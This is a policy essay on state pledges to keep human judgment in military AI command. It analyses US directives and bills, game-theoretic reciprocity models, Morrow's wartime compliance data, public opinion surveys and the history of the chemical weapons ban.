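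Britain made the most recent proposal in November 2026, when its prime minister called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The government hopes to secure that agreement in a "Manchester Compact" during its G20 presidency in 2027. The proposal concerns AI in general and has no agreed text. If the drafters want it to cover military command, they will have to say so, because many AI agreements exclude military uses.

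### The American revision of 2026

The change in American policy began before NSPM-11. On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. In February and March, as Liang describes, the Pentagon took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused contract changes that would remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. These safeguards restricted what the state could do with the models, although they were not a pledge by the state. NSPM-11 then directed agencies to ensure that no company could block the use of an AI system the military depends on.

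A government that promises to limit its military AI to "any lawful use" commits to nothing beyond existing law. The law of war requires commanders to distinguish civilians from combatants and to take precautions, but lawyers disagree about whether this implies that a person must weigh each attack. The promise therefore does not settle whether human judgment is required.

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. This fits the memorandum's policy section, which tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced models available without delay. The memorandum also says that commanders remain responsible and accountable at every level, but in a sentence about civil liberties and privacy. It comes closest to a promise about human command in its definitions. It requires the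 revised Directive 3000.09 to ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command, which it defines as a "succession of individuals" through which authority, direction and control pass.

On a strict reading, an AI system could not be a link in that chain because it is not an individual. This would rule out an AI formally holding command, but not delegation to it through routine approval. The memorandum's definition of "controllability" has a similar gap. It requires an ability to monitor and correct a system, but does not require that a human do either.

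The 90 days for updating the directive ended on 3 September 2026. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security discussed what it should contain, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text by early December. If it has not, the 2023 wording still stands, although a presidential order requires its replacement. The Pentagon's target for a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating is October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*), so the organisation that will use these weapons may be formed before the new rule is final.

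Congress could settle the rule itself. The Senate committee's bill takes the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" from the directive, but it would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise" that judgment, whereas the directive requires a design that allows them to. An operator who approved everything without reading it would satisfy the directive's design rule but probably breach the bill.

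The bill also adds some content to the phrase. According to Liang, weapons and related AI systems would have to:

- let human operators supervise them, and intervene or shut them down;
- have fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control;
- give their controllers adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

Under the bill, the Pentagon's operational testing office would check that systems work as expected against enemies who adapt, although the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The bill would create a repository of failures and near misses, which could include incidents like the false report about the Chinese ship. A separate section would have the Pentagon assess how AI affects the skills of its personnel. That matters to a pledge on human judgment because a commander who has never planned a campaign without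 software may be unable to reject its plan, even if she has the authority to.

The bill still urges the department to "maximize uses" of AI, and a Republican majority accepted text that came largely from two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The committee approved the whole bill by 18 votes to 9, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2026). All nine opponents were Democrats, including Gillibrand and Mark Kelly, whose own proposal supplied part of the AI text. But the bill authorises more than a trillion dollars of defence spending, so the vote is poor evidence of members' views on AI.

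The House committee's version would require the Pentagon to update its own directive, taking account of many of the same issues, but would leave more of the content to the department. The final wording was apparently still open on 22 October 2026, when the Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, urged legislators to include robust protections. The executive would keep deciding what it has promised under the House approach, whereas under the Senate's a president would need Congress's agreement to abandon the promise. Even then, the executive would initially decide what "appropriate" means.

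### Statements that mention a rival

Robert Work, the US deputy secretary of defence in 2016, made the best-known statement tying American restraint to a rival's. He said that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to a machine, but that it might face a competitor more willing to do so and would then have to decide how best to compete.

Work warned that the policy could change, but Directive 3000.09 contained no such condition before or after he spoke. Still, a rival had good reason to take the remark seriously, because deputy secretaries could revise the directive and signed both the 2012 and 2023 versions. The remark would have been a very loose trigger, since Work did not name the competitor or say how much delegation would count, and a willingness to delegate is harder to observe than delegation itself.

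Work was later vice-chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up to advise on the technology. Its final report, in 2021, recommended that the United States publicly affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and seek similar commitments from Russia and China. The recommended pledge was unconditional, as the commission did not advise Washington to wait for an answer or to withdraw its promise if none came.

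The commission opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, however, partly because it doubted that Russia and China would comply. A government that follows this advice promises to keep humans in control of nuclear launch without knowing what its rivals will do, but that same uncertainty stops it from making a similar promise about conventional weapons. This is reasonable if an automated nuclear launch would be a disaster for the country that automated it, whatever its enemies had done, while an air force slowed by waiting for human decisions might lose.

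For a time, the nuclear pledges followed the recommended order. The United States, Britain and France promised human control in 2022. In May 2024 an American official said that Washington would welcome similar statements from China and Russia, and that November Xi joined Biden in a narrower affirmation. This sequence fits what Peeler calls positive reciprocity, in which one side goes first. But Xi may have wanted human control for his own reasons, so we can't conclude from the sequence that the Western promises persuaded him.

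NSPM-11 is closer to Work's warning. Its opening section asserts that America's competitors have used AI and autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties", but names no competitor and gives no evidence. A few paragraphs later, the memorandum orders a new Directive 3000.09. It does not cite competitors' conduct as the reason for the new directive, and it gives other reasons for haste, including bureaucracy and dependence on single suppliers. But if the existing directive had contained the condition Work described, the White House's assertion about competitors would have amounted to declaring that condition met. The US government would have been the only judge of whether its rivals' conduct had released it from its pledge, even though it wanted more freedom.

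The table classifies the main texts. Even if a text states no condition that would release the government from its pledge, the government can still revoke or replace the text by the usual procedure.

| Text | Decision covered | Legal form | Stated release |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Nuclear use, including the steps that inform it | Policy statement | None |
| Joint US, British and French paper, 2022 | Nuclear use, including the steps that inform it | Political statement | None |
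| Biden–Xi affirmation, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political statement | None |
| US defence act for 2025 | Carrying out a president's nuclear decision | Statute declaring a policy | None |
| Senate committee bill, nuclear clause | The decision to launch or detonate | Draft statute | None |
| Senate committee bill, general clause | Use of force with autonomous weapons and military AI | Draft statute | None, but the standard is "appropriate" |
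| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Use of force with weapon systems | Internal Pentagon policy | Waiver of senior review for urgent need; the standard is "appropriate" |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Military AI in general | Non-binding declaration | None, but many of its standards are "appropriate" |
| China's paper, 2022 | Weapons that meet every criterion | Negotiating proposal | Not yet a commitment |
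| Work's remarks, 2016 | Lethal decisions | Official's public comment | A rival's readiness to delegate might lead to a rethink |

### How vague wording can replace a condition

Almost all of these promises are unconditional as written, but a government that has promised "appropriate" human judgment may be able to loosen its restraint in response to a rival without revoking the promise.

Suppose a ministry has promised to keep appropriate human judgment in command, and normally gives its theatre commander half an hour to question a campaign plan. Then the enemy automates its staff work and starts moving its launchers every twelve minutes, so the ministry decides that five minutes is appropriate. When the enemy speeds up again, the ministry allows one minute, and the commander begins approving plans in batches. She is no longer weighing them, which means she has delegated the judgment. The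 wording of the promise has not changed, and at each step the ministry's lawyers could argue that the ministry was keeping it.

This works because the standard varies with circumstances, including a rival's behaviour. Directive 3000.09 already makes a limited allowance for an enemy's speed. It exempts from senior review certain operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. The exemption is sensible, because a sailor cannot deliberate over each incoming missile. But a planner could make the same argument about launchers that are about to move, and then about the whole campaign.

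A vague unconditional pledge can bind a government less than a well-drafted conditional one. To use a written trigger, the government would have to announce that a particular rival had done a particular thing, and allies, legislators and the rival could dispute the claim. The trigger might also release the government from its pledge only against the offender, as many reservations to the Geneva Protocol did, and the pledge could restore the restraint once the offender stopped. With a vague standard, the ministry makes no announcement and presents no evidence. The one-minute review may become routine against every enemy, and no clause requires a return to half an hour when the fast enemy slows down.

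There is still a reasonable case for vague wording. The United States told the UN in 2016 that the right amount of judgment depends on the situation, which is true. A rule that required thirty minutes for every decision would be absurd for missile defence, and a government might abandon it altogether in the first week of a war. The government might keep a flexible standard, which it could tighten again later. Vague wording also allows states with very different forces to sign the same text, as NATO's members have.

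That case supports different standards for different decisions, but it is not a reason to leave any of those standards without a lower limit. The nuclear promises show that governments can set such a limit when they want to. Under the Senate committee's nuclear clause, a president could not lawfully automate the launch decision even if a rival had done so, however short the warning time. The general clause gives much less protection. Its requirements for supervision, shutdown and manual control would exclude a machine that nobody could stop, but a commander using a system that met them all could still approve sixty plans in an hour.

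A minimum standard for operational command would have to cover the person as well as the equipment. For example, a pledge could require that, before any plan proceeds, an officer who has not seen the AI's recommendation assess whether a strike might bring another country into the war. This requirement would sometimes make the commander miss her chance to strike the launchers. A government unwilling to accept that against an automated enemy could write the exception into its pledge, and its rivals would then know what would release it from the requirement.

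## Reciprocity in theory and in the record of war

A government that states what would release it from a pledge also makes a threat. If it promises to have officers judge its campaign plans for as long as its rival does, the rival learns that handing this work to machines would end the government's restraint too. Game theory can show when such a threat should work, and the wars of the twentieth century offer some evidence on whether it does.

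### Two states and a repeated choice

Suppose two rival states choose each period between keeping human judgment in command and delegating to AI. A period is the time a state needs to notice what the other has done and change its own practice, perhaps several months. If both keep human judgment, each gets a payoff of 3 per period. If both delegate, each gets 1, because neither is faster than the other and both run a higher risk of accidental war. If only one delegates, it gets 4 because it is faster, and the other gets 0.

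If the states made this choice only once, both would delegate. If its rival holds back, a state gets 4 by delegating and 3 by holding back. If its rival delegates, it gets 1 by delegating and 0 by holding back. Both therefore end up with 1 when they could have had 3 by both holding back, which game theorists call the prisoner's dilemma.

States that face this choice repeatedly have something to lose by delegating. Suppose each threatens to delegate forever once the other has delegated. A violator then gains 1 immediately and loses 2 in every later period. How much those losses matter to it depends on how heavily it weights the future. At a weight of 0.9, a payoff in the next period counts for 90% as much as one now, and a payoff two periods away counts for 81%. At any weight w, the later losses add up to 2w/(1 − w) in present terms, which equals the immediate gain of 1 when w is 1/3. The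 threat can therefore restrain even a government that cares about the next period only a third as much as about this one, but not a government that expects the war to be decided before anyone can respond.

This result assumes that nobody can delegate unnoticed. If the rival has only some chance of noticing in each period, the violator still gains 1 but suffers the later losses only if it is caught. Restraint then requires the chance of detection to be at least (1 − w)/(2w). At a weight of 0.9, the later losses are worth 18, so a chance of 1/18, or just under 6%, is enough. For a less patient government with a weight of 0.5, they are worth only 2, and the chance must be at least 1/2. A patient government will therefore hold back even if its rival's intelligence service is poor, because it has a long and valuable arrangement to lose.

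False alarms are a bigger problem. Suppose that in each period each side has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the other has delegated. The chance that neither makes this mistake is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. The arrangement therefore has roughly a one in ten chance of collapsing in any period, and lasts about ten periods on average even if neither state ever breaks its word. At a weight of 0.9, permanent restraint would be worth 30 to each state and permanent delegation 10. False alarms reduce the value of the arrangement to about 21, which removes nearly half the benefit of restraint. They also make cheating more tempting, because each state has less to lose and its rival may punish it even if it is honest. To discourage cheating, the chance of catching a real violation must rise from under 6% to about 16%.

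Anyone drafting a trigger has to trade false accusations against missed violations. A government that demands strong evidence before it declares itself released will rarely accuse an innocent rival, but it will miss more real delegation. Accepting weaker evidence will catch more violations but also end more arrangements that both sides were keeping.

Even perfect detection does not guarantee restraint in this game. If each state expects the other to delegate in every period, both do best by delegating. For restraint to hold, each must expect it of the other. Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, calls such a shared expectation a "common conjecture" and argues that public treaties help to create one. A pledge on AI in command could do the same if both sides understood its trigger the same way.

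### When delegating alone pays less

The payoffs so far include a large reward for delegating alone. Suppose instead that a lone delegator gets only 2, perhaps because its fast headquarters makes serious mistakes, and that the other payoffs stay the same. A state facing a restrained rival now does better by restraining itself too, which yields 3 rather than 2. Against a delegating rival, it still does better by delegating. If q is the probability that the rival will restrain itself, restraint yields 3q on average and delegation yields 2q + (1 − q). The two are equal when q is 1/2. Restraint is therefore the best reply once a state thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to restrain itself, so the states in this game need reassurance more than threats.

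Game theorists call this a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use it to describe a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. With the payoffs assigned as their text describes, mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1, and holding back alone 0. The threshold then falls to 1/9, so a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. They conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still support an agreement. That follows from their payoffs, but the threshold is low because they place a very high value on avoiding a race to superintelligence. Two theatre headquarters may gain much less from both keeping human judgment in command.

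In a trust dilemma, an unconditional pledge can work better than a conditional one. A rival that believes the unconditional pledge is certain of restraint and has no reason to delegate, while a conditional pledge leaves it wondering whether a false alarm will release the other side from its promise. But it is hard to make an unconditional pledge believable. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment could change a state's calculations when its survival is at stake. They suggest, among other things, a conditional commitment, in which one state binds itself to cooperate if the other does.

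In some cases delegation may harm the delegator whatever its rival does. Suppose two restrained states get 3 each, two delegating states get 0 each, and a lone delegator gets 2 while its restrained rival gets 1. Each state then gets 1 more from restraint than from delegation, whatever the other does. A state gives up nothing by pledging restraint unconditionally, because it would choose restraint anyway. A conditional pledge would include an empty threat to delegate if the rival did, since carrying it out would reduce the state's own payoff from 1 to 0.

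| | Delegating alone pays | Restraint pays if shared | Delegation always backfires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep human judgment | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each |
| One delegates | 4 to the delegator, 0 to the other | 2 to the delegator, 0 to the other | 2 to the delegator, 1 to the other |
| Both delegate | 1 each | 1 each | 0 each |
| Best reply to a restrained rival, in a single period | Delegate | Restrain | Restrain |
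| Best reply to a delegating rival, in a single period | Delegate | Delegate | Restrain |
| Unconditional pledge | Invites the rival to delegate, unless the state can respond by other means | Reassures the rival, if the rival believes it | Costs nothing |
| Conditional pledge | Can sustain restraint, if violations are visible enough | Can sustain restraint, but false alarms undermine it | Contains a threat that nobody should believe |

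A government therefore needs some idea of which game it is in before it can choose sensibly between the two kinds of pledge, and the game may differ between nuclear launch and an air campaign. The two states in the game are identical, but real states seldom are, so a government also has to consider that its rival may value the outcomes differently.

### Forgiveness and first steps

A threat to delegate forever is wasteful if alarms can be false. A state could instead respond to an apparent violation by delegating for one period and then returning to human judgment. If violations are always detected, this is enough to deter them at a weight of 0.9, because the violator gains only 1 and loses 2 in the next period, which is worth 1.8 now. With false alarms at the same 5%, the two states would average about 2.8 per period and would never become stuck at 1.

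However, a brief response deters only if violations usually come to light. A government that expects a single period of retaliation will cheat unless it has at least a 56% chance of being caught, even without false alarms. A response lasting five periods lowers the required chance to about 14%. Short responses therefore suit visible breaches, such as firing a forbidden weapon, while hidden breaches call for long responses, which make each false alarm more harmful. Delegation in a headquarters is a hidden breach, so a forgiving trigger would be desirable but might not deter much.

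The best-known work on forgiving strategies is *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. It describes two computer tournaments, with 14 and 62 entries, in which programs played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Both were won by tit for tat, a program that cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's last move. But tit for tat handles mistakes badly. If one of two such players delegates by accident, the other delegates in the next period, and they take turns delegating until another accident breaks the pattern. With the payoffs used here, each would average 2 per period while this lasted, instead of 3.

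In 1995 Axelrod and Jianzhong Wu tested some repairs to tit for tat in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. They made the programs carry out the wrong move 1% of the time. A generous version, which overlooks about one defection in ten, did very well against programs that had not adapted to such errors. A contrite version, which accepts retaliation for its own mistaken defections without answering it, did better still against programs that had adapted.

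Contrition works only if the side at fault knows it. A defence ministry that discovered its staff had been approving plans unread could admit this and accept a temporary response from its rival. But if the rival had raised a false alarm, the ministry would not believe it had done anything wrong and would see the response as the first violation. Generosity is the better remedy in that case, because it does not require the two sides to agree on what happened. A treaty could build in generosity by requiring two separate findings of delegation before any party was released from its pledge.

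Tit for tat assumes that somebody cooperates first, which is hard for governments that already distrust each other. To address this, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962) that one state announce a small conciliatory step, carry it out on schedule whether or not its rival had promised anything, and invite the rival to reciprocate. The step should be easy to verify and leave the state able to defend itself. If the rival reciprocated, larger steps would follow. If the rival took advantage, the state would resist firmly, but only enough to restore the earlier position.

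Osgood's plan begins with narrow, unconditional pledges and makes larger ones depend on what the rival has done. A government might promise that for six months its officers would personally assess every planned strike near a neutral border, and extend the rule to whole campaigns if its rival did the same.

The game gives a rough idea of when this is worth trying. Two states stuck in mutual delegation each get 1 per period. A state that restrains itself alone for one period gives up that 1, but gains 2 in every later period if its rival then joins in for good. At a weight of 0.9 those gains are worth 18, so restraint makes sense if the chance of a lasting reply is greater than 1 in 18. At a weight of 0.5 the chance must be greater than 1 in 2. This assumes that the state can survive a period of getting 0, which is more plausible in peacetime than when an enemy's launchers are already out of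 their shelters.

### Compliance in twentieth-century wars

The best evidence on whether states at war answer violations in kind comes from a study that Morrow first published in 2007 and later expanded into a book. It covers interstate wars from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. Morrow and his assistants rated how each state treated each of its enemies on nine subjects in the laws of war, using four levels from full compliance to frequent major violations. France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War and Germany's treatment of French prisoners count as separate cases. Where they found no evidence, they assumed a standard level of compliance. Excluding those cases, apart from the ones on chemical and biological weapons, left 947. Of these, 41% showed full compliance and 6% showed frequent major violations.

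The two sides usually complied to a similar degree. In one comparison, enemies were at the same level in more than half of the cases and no more than one level apart in over 90%. Similar behaviour alone would not prove that one side was responding to the other, since a brutal war might make both behave worse. Morrow therefore used statistical methods designed to separate the effect of the enemy's conduct from its causes, and controlled for the subject, the intensity of the war and the balance of power. Each side's compliance was still linked to the other's, but the two matched only loosely, and he cautions that reciprocity in war "is not a tit-for-tat process".

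When both sides had ratified the relevant treaty, their responses to each other's violations were 28% to 162% stronger than when only one side or neither had. Full compliance was also somewhat more common. This is what one would expect if ratification worked like a conditional pledge, letting each side know what the other would do and what would make it stop.

Overall compliance was lowest, and the two sides' behaviour matched least, when only one side had ratified. Ratifying alone restrained democracies but made little difference to other governments. Morrow infers that "unilateral restraint is not a good thing", which goes further than the evidence allows. A government that refuses to ratify a treaty on prisoners may already intend to mistreat them, in which case its enemy's ratification did not cause the abuse. Ratifying alone is also a poor proxy for an unconditional pledge, because many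 of these treaties released a party from its obligations if its enemy had not joined. Still, the finding gives a democracy reason to doubt that its own promise will be enough to improve a rival's behaviour.

Non-democracies that attached reservations when they ratified committed slightly more violations than those that ratified without any, but there was no such pattern among democracies. Morrow suggests that democracies used reservations to settle specific problems with treaties they meant to keep. He counted reservations of every kind, so this is only indirect evidence about reciprocity conditions. Still, it suggests that asking for a condition is not always a sign of bad faith.

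Compliance varied more with the subject than with almost anything else. From best to worst, the order was:

1. chemical and biological weapons;
2. armistices and ceasefires;
3. conduct at sea;
4. aerial bombing;
5. cultural property;
6. treatment of the wounded;
7. prisoners of war;
8. treatment of civilians.

(Morrow analysed declarations of war, the ninth subject, separately.) The ranking roughly follows how many people can commit a violation. A soldier cannot use gas unless commanders supply it, but anyone with a rifle can shoot a prisoner. When individuals can break the rules on their own, an enemy struggles to tell whether a violation reflects policy or indiscipline, which is the false-alarm problem again. On the four subjects least open to individual violations, both sides complied fully in 57% of pairs when both had ratified and in 37% when neither had. But once somebody had broken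 the rules on those subjects, ratification no longer improved compliance.

Morrow estimates that after one side's first violation, the other had about a five in six chance of committing its own within five days, and a 95% chance within a month. He could not establish that each of these later violations was meant as retaliation. First violations also tended to come early, which fits the idea that a state with something to gain from breaking a rule will do so while the gain is largest. He judged that in at least 11 of the 17 cases in which a state unexpectedly began serious violations early in a war, the violations favoured that state even if its victim retaliated. For example, Italy bombed Ethiopian civilians, and Ethiopia had too few aircraft to respond in kind.

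Cases like Ethiopia's do not fit the symmetrical game. The legal scholar Eric Posner, in *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy*, points out that fear of retaliation fails to enforce a rule that puts one side at a disadvantage. That side may gain from abandoning the rule even if its enemy does the same. A state with slow officers and good software might see a rule requiring human judgment this way, and would not worry much about an enemy's threat to delegate decisions to software in return.

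States also seemed to retaliate in the same area as the original violation. Morrow looked for signs that, for instance, abuse of prisoners by one side led to attacks on civilians by the other. Of 28 possible links between areas, only 5 were statistically significant even by a lenient standard, and 2 of those ran in the wrong direction. Chance alone would produce about three. If this pattern held for military command, a state that caught its rival delegating command would be more likely to do the same than to break some unrelated rule. Morrow did not record lawful responses such as sanctions, so we cannot tell from his data whether those would work as well.

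Few states kept their restraint under heavy provocation. When one side committed frequent major violations and the other behaved well, the latter had often lacked the means to retaliate. Only seven cases, all concerning the wounded, led Morrow to conclude that a state had consciously chosen not to respond. That is discouraging for unconditional pledges, though most of the wars in the data came before, or barely overlapped with, wide acceptance of the 1949 ban on reprisals. Restraint can also bring benefits that don't appear in a comparison of two enemies. Peeler recalls in a Lieber Institute article that John McCain, a senator and former prisoner of war, wanted the United States to keep to the Geneva Conventions after 2001 even though its enemies did not, partly to preserve its claim to decent treatment in future.

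When Morrow published the full study in 2014 as *Order within Anarchy*, the main findings on ratification and reciprocity stood. Valentino, Huth and Croco (2006) had reached a bleaker conclusion about the law's protection of civilians. In *Covenants Without the Sword*, they studied all interstate wars from 1900 to 2003 and estimated how many civilians each side had killed intentionally. States that had signed the Hague or Geneva Conventions killed no fewer than states that had not. This held for democracies, for wars in which both sides belonged to the treaty, and when the researchers left out the two world wars. States killed more civilians in long wars, wars of attrition and wars against guerrillas, and when they had expansive aims.

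The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Valentino and colleagues counted only civilian deaths, and the treatment of civilians came last in Morrow's ranking. Civilians can rarely hit back, many armed people are in a position to harm them, and a state may believe that killing them will force an early surrender. None of the conditions that make reciprocity work is present. Even so, the result shows that mutual acceptance of a rule can achieve very little if breaking it looks like a way to win. That matters for operational command, where the argument for delegating is that it helps a side win.

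### Public support when a rival has the weapon

A democratic government that wants to keep its pledge after a rival has delegated would need some support at home. Surveys suggest that a rival's actions shift public opinion, but less than one might fear.

In August 2018 Brookings polled 2,000 American internet users. Asked whether AI should be developed for warfare, 30% said yes, 39% said no and the rest were unsure. Asked the same question on the assumption that adversaries were already developing such AI, 45% said yes, still short of a majority, and 25% said no. The share who were unsure barely changed, so the net movement was from opposition to support. The same people answered both questions and could see the contrast between them, so this was not an experiment.

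In experiments published in 2016 in *Research & Politics*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz gave randomly chosen groups of Americans different information about autonomous weapons and compared their answers. People who read that other countries or non-state groups were developing the weapons became significantly more willing to have the United States develop them. They also became more willing to see the weapons used if this would protect American troops. The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems* quotes Horowitz saying that moral qualms go away once adversaries are developing and deploying the technology.

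The figures in Horowitz's article were less dramatic than that remark. Charli Carpenter, whose earlier survey he had built on, criticised the article in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016). She noted that, without prompting, 48% of his respondents opposed the weapons and 38% supported them. About half still objected after reading that the weapons were necessary and effective. She also complained that he had tested only information likely to raise support, leaving out malfunctions and civilian deaths. Horowitz replied in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that some groups had read that the weapons were no more effective than others, and that he had wanted to find out how firm the known opposition was. He acknowledged using a convenience sample, which does not represent the whole population. The two agree that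 opinion depends on context. Both the shift in opinion and the resistance to it are substantial, which matters for a pledge.

Horowitz and Maxey (2026) argue in *Morally opposed?* that the stability of people's attitudes toward autonomous weapons depends on moral conviction and on whether they are concerned about the inherent nature of the weapons or about their results. Someone who thinks a machine should never decide to kill has no obvious reason to reconsider because an enemy's machine does, while someone who fears that the weapons will malfunction might reconsider if the enemy's seem to work.

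An enemy's conduct may affect public opinion more than whether it is a state or a terrorist group. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* summarises an experiment that Rosendorf, Smetana, Vranka and Dahlmann ran in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Whether respondents read about a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected opinion similarly in all four countries. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall, so a pledge between China and a Western democracy might face different domestic pressures in each country.

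The largest recent survey is also the closest to the subject of command, because it separates decision support from autonomous action. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, about six lethal and non-lethal military uses of AI with differing amounts of human control. They ran the survey in January 2026. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. People drew much weaker distinctions among the other uses, and those who saw AI as beneficial in general were the most supportive. In Europe, people who distrusted Russia were more supportive.

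Surprisingly, people who saw greater risks in AI also supported its military use more. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may regard military AI as a strategic necessity. These are correlations, so they do not show that anyone would change their mind if Russia delegated command decisions to AI. But they suggest that the public would more readily defend a promise about machines that kill than one about who writes the campaign plan. None of these surveys included a scenario in which a rival had broken a promise to keep humans in command, so none directly measures how people would react if the trigger in a conditional pledge were met.

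### Decisions that outsiders do not see

All this evidence concerns acts that leave traces. Mistreated prisoners may survive to testify, and gas leaves casualties. Even so, Morrow found that missing information was an immense problem, because people who commit atrocities try to conceal them. For chemical weapons, he assumed that a state had complied if specialist histories reported no use. That is reasonable for gas, because investigators have searched thoroughly for evidence of its use. A researcher who made the same assumption about delegation would count every headquarters as compliant unless someone disclosed a violation.

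It is also unclear where command decisions would fall in his ranking. Letting software launch nuclear weapons resembles the use of gas, since only a few people at the top could make that decision. Fielding a planning system that issues its own orders is also a decision for the centre. But delegation by routine approval needs no decision. Hundreds of staff officers can each stop reading the plans they sign, against orders and without telling anyone, so a ministry might sincerely believe that it was keeping its promise. In that respect a pledge on operational command looks more like the rules on prisoners, where compliance was poor and enemies could not tell policy from indiscipline.

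Clear rules might help, but the wartime record offers little evidence about vague ones. Morrow found only ten cases in which both sides had ratified a treaty and the violation was in real legal dispute. A standard such as "appropriate" human judgment would constantly produce such disputes, because each side could regard its own shortened reviews as appropriate and the other's as delegation.

The speed of wartime responses is worrying for the same reason. States that answered violations within five days were usually responding to something they could see. With AI in command, an enemy would mostly see orders that seem to come too quickly for anyone to have weighed them. Good staff work, plans prepared in advance and actual delegation can all give that impression. In the game, a 5% chance of misreading the other side ended restraint after about ten periods, and nobody has measured the real figure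 for headquarters. The false report about the Chinese ship's cargo came to light, but a mistaken belief about how carefully foreign officers read their plans might never be corrected.

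## Chemical weapons: from a reserved right of retaliation to full renunciation

In Morrow's study of twentieth-century wars, states followed the rules on chemical and biological weapons better than any others. For most of the century the rule on chemical weapons was conditional, because the main powers reserved the right to respond in kind. In the 1990s most states promised never to use chemical weapons, even against an enemy that had already used them. Few other cases allow such a direct comparison of conditional and unconditional pledges.

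### How the ban became a promise not to strike first

The parties to the 1925 Geneva Protocol accepted a ban on chemical and bacteriological warfare and agreed to be bound "as between themselves". Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, draws two conditions from those words. First, the ban applied only between parties, so it did not protect a state that had not joined, a colony or an insurgent group. Second, the Protocol was a contract, so a party that used gas released its victim from the ban.

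Several governments explicitly reserved a right to retaliate when they joined the Protocol. France declared in 1926 that the Protocol would not bind it toward an enemy whose forces or allies broke the rules, and the Soviet Union and Britain made similar reservations. These reservations turned the Protocol into a ban on first use, according to NTI, a research organisation that works on weapons of mass destruction. A list in the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War of Asphyxiating* shows that the American reservation, made only in 1975, covered chemical agents alone, so the United States reserved no right to answer a biological attack with biological weapons.

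The Protocol restricted only the use of these weapons, so a party could make and store as much gas as it liked. The delegates in 1925 knew that this left countries without a chemical industry exposed. Zanders notes that such countries would have had no reply to a rival with a large chemical industry, so the right to retaliate was of no use to them.

### Roosevelt's threat

The United States had signed the Protocol but did not ratify it until 1975, so in the Second World War its restraint depended on the president's pledge. On 8 June 1943 Franklin Roosevelt said that the country would "under no circumstances" use chemical weapons "unless they are first used by our enemies", as the U.S. Department of State's *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War of Asphyxiating, Poisonous* records. He said he would treat a gas attack on any of the Allies as an attack on the United States. He promised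 "full and swift retaliation in kind" against munitions centres, seaports and other military targets throughout the attacker's territory, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past's *Poison Gas Warfare*.

This seemingly precise trigger had already been tested. A year earlier, Roosevelt (1942), in *Statement by President Roosevelt on June 5, 1942*, cited "authoritative reports" that Japanese forces were using gas in China and threatened retaliation if Japan persisted. Chinese reports of gas attacks continued, but American forces never responded with gas. Britain's reservation applied to any enemy whose allies broke the ban. Read literally, it allowed Britain to use gas against Germany because of what Japan was doing in China, but Britain did not do so either.

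Roosevelt's warnings also left room to argue about which acts counted. The historian John Ellis van Courtland Moon recounts in *Pressing at the Limits* that in September 1944 the Hebrew Committee of National Liberation, a Jewish campaign group, asked the American Joint Chiefs of Staff to threaten Germany with retaliation in kind unless the gassing of Jews stopped. The committee pointed out that the warnings covered poison gas used against civilians. Its reading fitted the president's words, but no such threat followed. In both cases the trigger allowed the United States to retaliate but did not oblige it to.

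According to the Evening Post's *German Repudiation* (1943), Berlin radio claimed that the "Anglo-Saxons" were using Roosevelt's warning to create an alibi for using banned weapons themselves. This was propaganda, but the suspicion is hard to dispel because preparing to retaliate looks much like preparing to attack.

Preparing to retaliate was itself dangerous. In December 1943 German aircraft bombed the Italian port of Bari and sank an American ship carrying mustard bombs, which the Allies had brought to the region in case Germany used gas first. Mustard agent spread through the harbour and killed more than 80 servicemen. The doctors treating the casualties had not been told about the cargo and had to work out where the agent had come from. If they had wrongly blamed the German bombers, Roosevelt's condition for retaliating would have seemed to be met.

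### Why the European powers did not use gas

Germany and Britain both had large stocks of gas, so fear of retaliation is an obvious explanation for their restraint. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1994), a paper opposing the treaty that later banned these weapons, calls their restraint one of history's clearest cases of successful deterrence. The states that were attacked with gas in those years fit this account, because they could not respond in kind. Italy gassed the Ethiopians, although it had ratified the Protocol without reservations in 1928, and Japan gassed the Chinese. By contrast, the Axis states knew that the Western Allies had gas, according to *Holding Their Breath* (2024), EuropeNow's review of Marion Girard Dorsey's book on Allied policy.

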